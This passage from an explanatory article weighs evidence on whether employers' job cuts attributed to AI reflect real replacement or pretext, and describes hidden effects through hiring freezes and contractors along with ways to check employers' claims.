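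Huang's argument about timing applies only to cuts made before roughly December 2025, when he thinks AI became useful. Those are only about a third of the cuts that Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023. Even among those, it doesn't apply to cuts by employers that expected AI to improve, even if their expectations were premature.

Stories about AI replacing workers advertise what both men's companies sell, but they also frighten the public and make regulation more likely. Their statements are therefore hard to interpret as evidence either way.

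Bank economists are skeptical too. Deutsche Bank analysts coined the term "AI redundancy washing" for the practice in January 2026, according to TechRadar. Goldman Sachs economists wrote in their outlook for 2027 that a wave of AI-driven layoffs had not yet happened, Cameron reported, though they expected AI to displace more workers in later years. The economists were looking for a wave large enough to affect the whole economy, so AI could still have caused some of the cuts attributed to it.

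### The case that employers understate AI's effect

Employers can use AI to reduce staff without citing it as a reason for job cuts. The chief executives of Bank of America, IBM, Shopify and Williams-Sonoma have said they expect to hire fewer people because of AI, according to *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers*. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites a Yale publication that calls this a "big freeze", in which companies rely on hiring freezes and normal turnover instead of dismissals.

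The finance executives' forecasts suggest that such hidden reductions could be large. Baslandze and colleagues estimated from these forecasts that AI would lead to about 502,000 fewer US jobs in 2026 (95% confidence interval: 262,000 to 741,000). Even the low end is nearly twice the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI through November.

That forecast is rough. It dates from late 2025, and the executives chose from ranges, so an expected decline of 1% counts the same as one of 5%. Half of the companies also said that AI would not replace any roles. But the forecast subtracts the job growth that small companies expected from AI, so large companies would lose more jobs than the net figure shows.

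*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) uses a simulation to illustrate how AI can reduce employment without layoffs. In a market that began with 250 positions, AI systems competed with people for jobs at 70% of the human wage. Their arrival reduced human employment by an average of 12.2 workers. When dismissals were banned, human employment still fell by 5.0, because AI won openings that people would otherwise have filled. Even a perfect count of layoffs would therefore have missed about two-fifths of the effect. That share depends on the model's assumptions, including that AI applies for jobs several times as often as people do, so it is not an estimate for the US.

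The AI total can also leave out job cuts at contractors. Suppose the insurer pays an outside call center to answer its customers, then ends the contract because software can do the work. The insurer has no job cuts to announce. The call center lays off its staff and truthfully cites the lost contract, which is a separate reason in the Challenger count.

An employer may also describe job cuts caused by AI as restructuring. If AI was the main cause of one in five of the restructuring cuts that Challenger recorded through August, counting those cuts under AI would have raised the AI total by about 13%.

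More than half of laid-off workers think AI was the unstated reason they lost their jobs, according to Human Resources Director's *AI layoffs shatter trust in corporate leadership* (2026). Like the workers in the YouGov survey, they may not know why managers cut their jobs.

### How to tell replacement from a pretext

Outsiders can check an employer's explanation against what happened before and after the cuts. The table shows what they might find at the insurer.

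| Observation | If AI replaced the claims handlers | If AI was a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| AI in use before the cut | The software was already processing most claims | The insurer had run a small trial, or had no software |
| Tasks named | The insurer says which forms the software reads and how many | It refers only to efficiency or the "AI era" |
| Output per worker | The remaining handlers settle more claims each, with no more errors or delays | Each handler settles as many as before because there are fewer claims, or a backlog grows |
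| Rehiring for the same roles | The insurer leaves the jobs empty | It soon advertises for claims handlers, perhaps under another title or abroad |

None of these observations alone is enough to establish whether AI was the real reason. Output per worker can rise because people work longer hours. Rehiring may mean the employer made an honest mistake. Klarna's return to hiring, for example, shows that its AI could not do everything customers wanted, but it does not show that Klarna had invented the explanation.

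Cuts made in expectation of AI need a second check later. An insurer that cuts jobs now but plans to install its AI software next year would look today as if it were falsely blaming AI, but in two years the software might be processing most of its claims. If a company cuts jobs to pay for AI, its budget should show spending on AI rising as payroll falls.

Oxford Economics applied the productivity test to the whole economy. It argued that productivity growth should be speeding up if AI were replacing workers at scale, and found in January 2026 that growth generally wasn't speeding up. This is a reasonable argument against mass replacement, but it can't settle whether particular employers told the truth. Even if AI had replaced every worker whose job cut was attributed to it through November, with no loss of output, national output per worker would have risen by only about 0.09%.

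Company-level data would be more informative. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* calls for evidence from job postings and from workers' moves between jobs. Postings would show whether an employer refilled the roles it had cut, and workers' next jobs would show whether some of them were doing the same work for a contractor.
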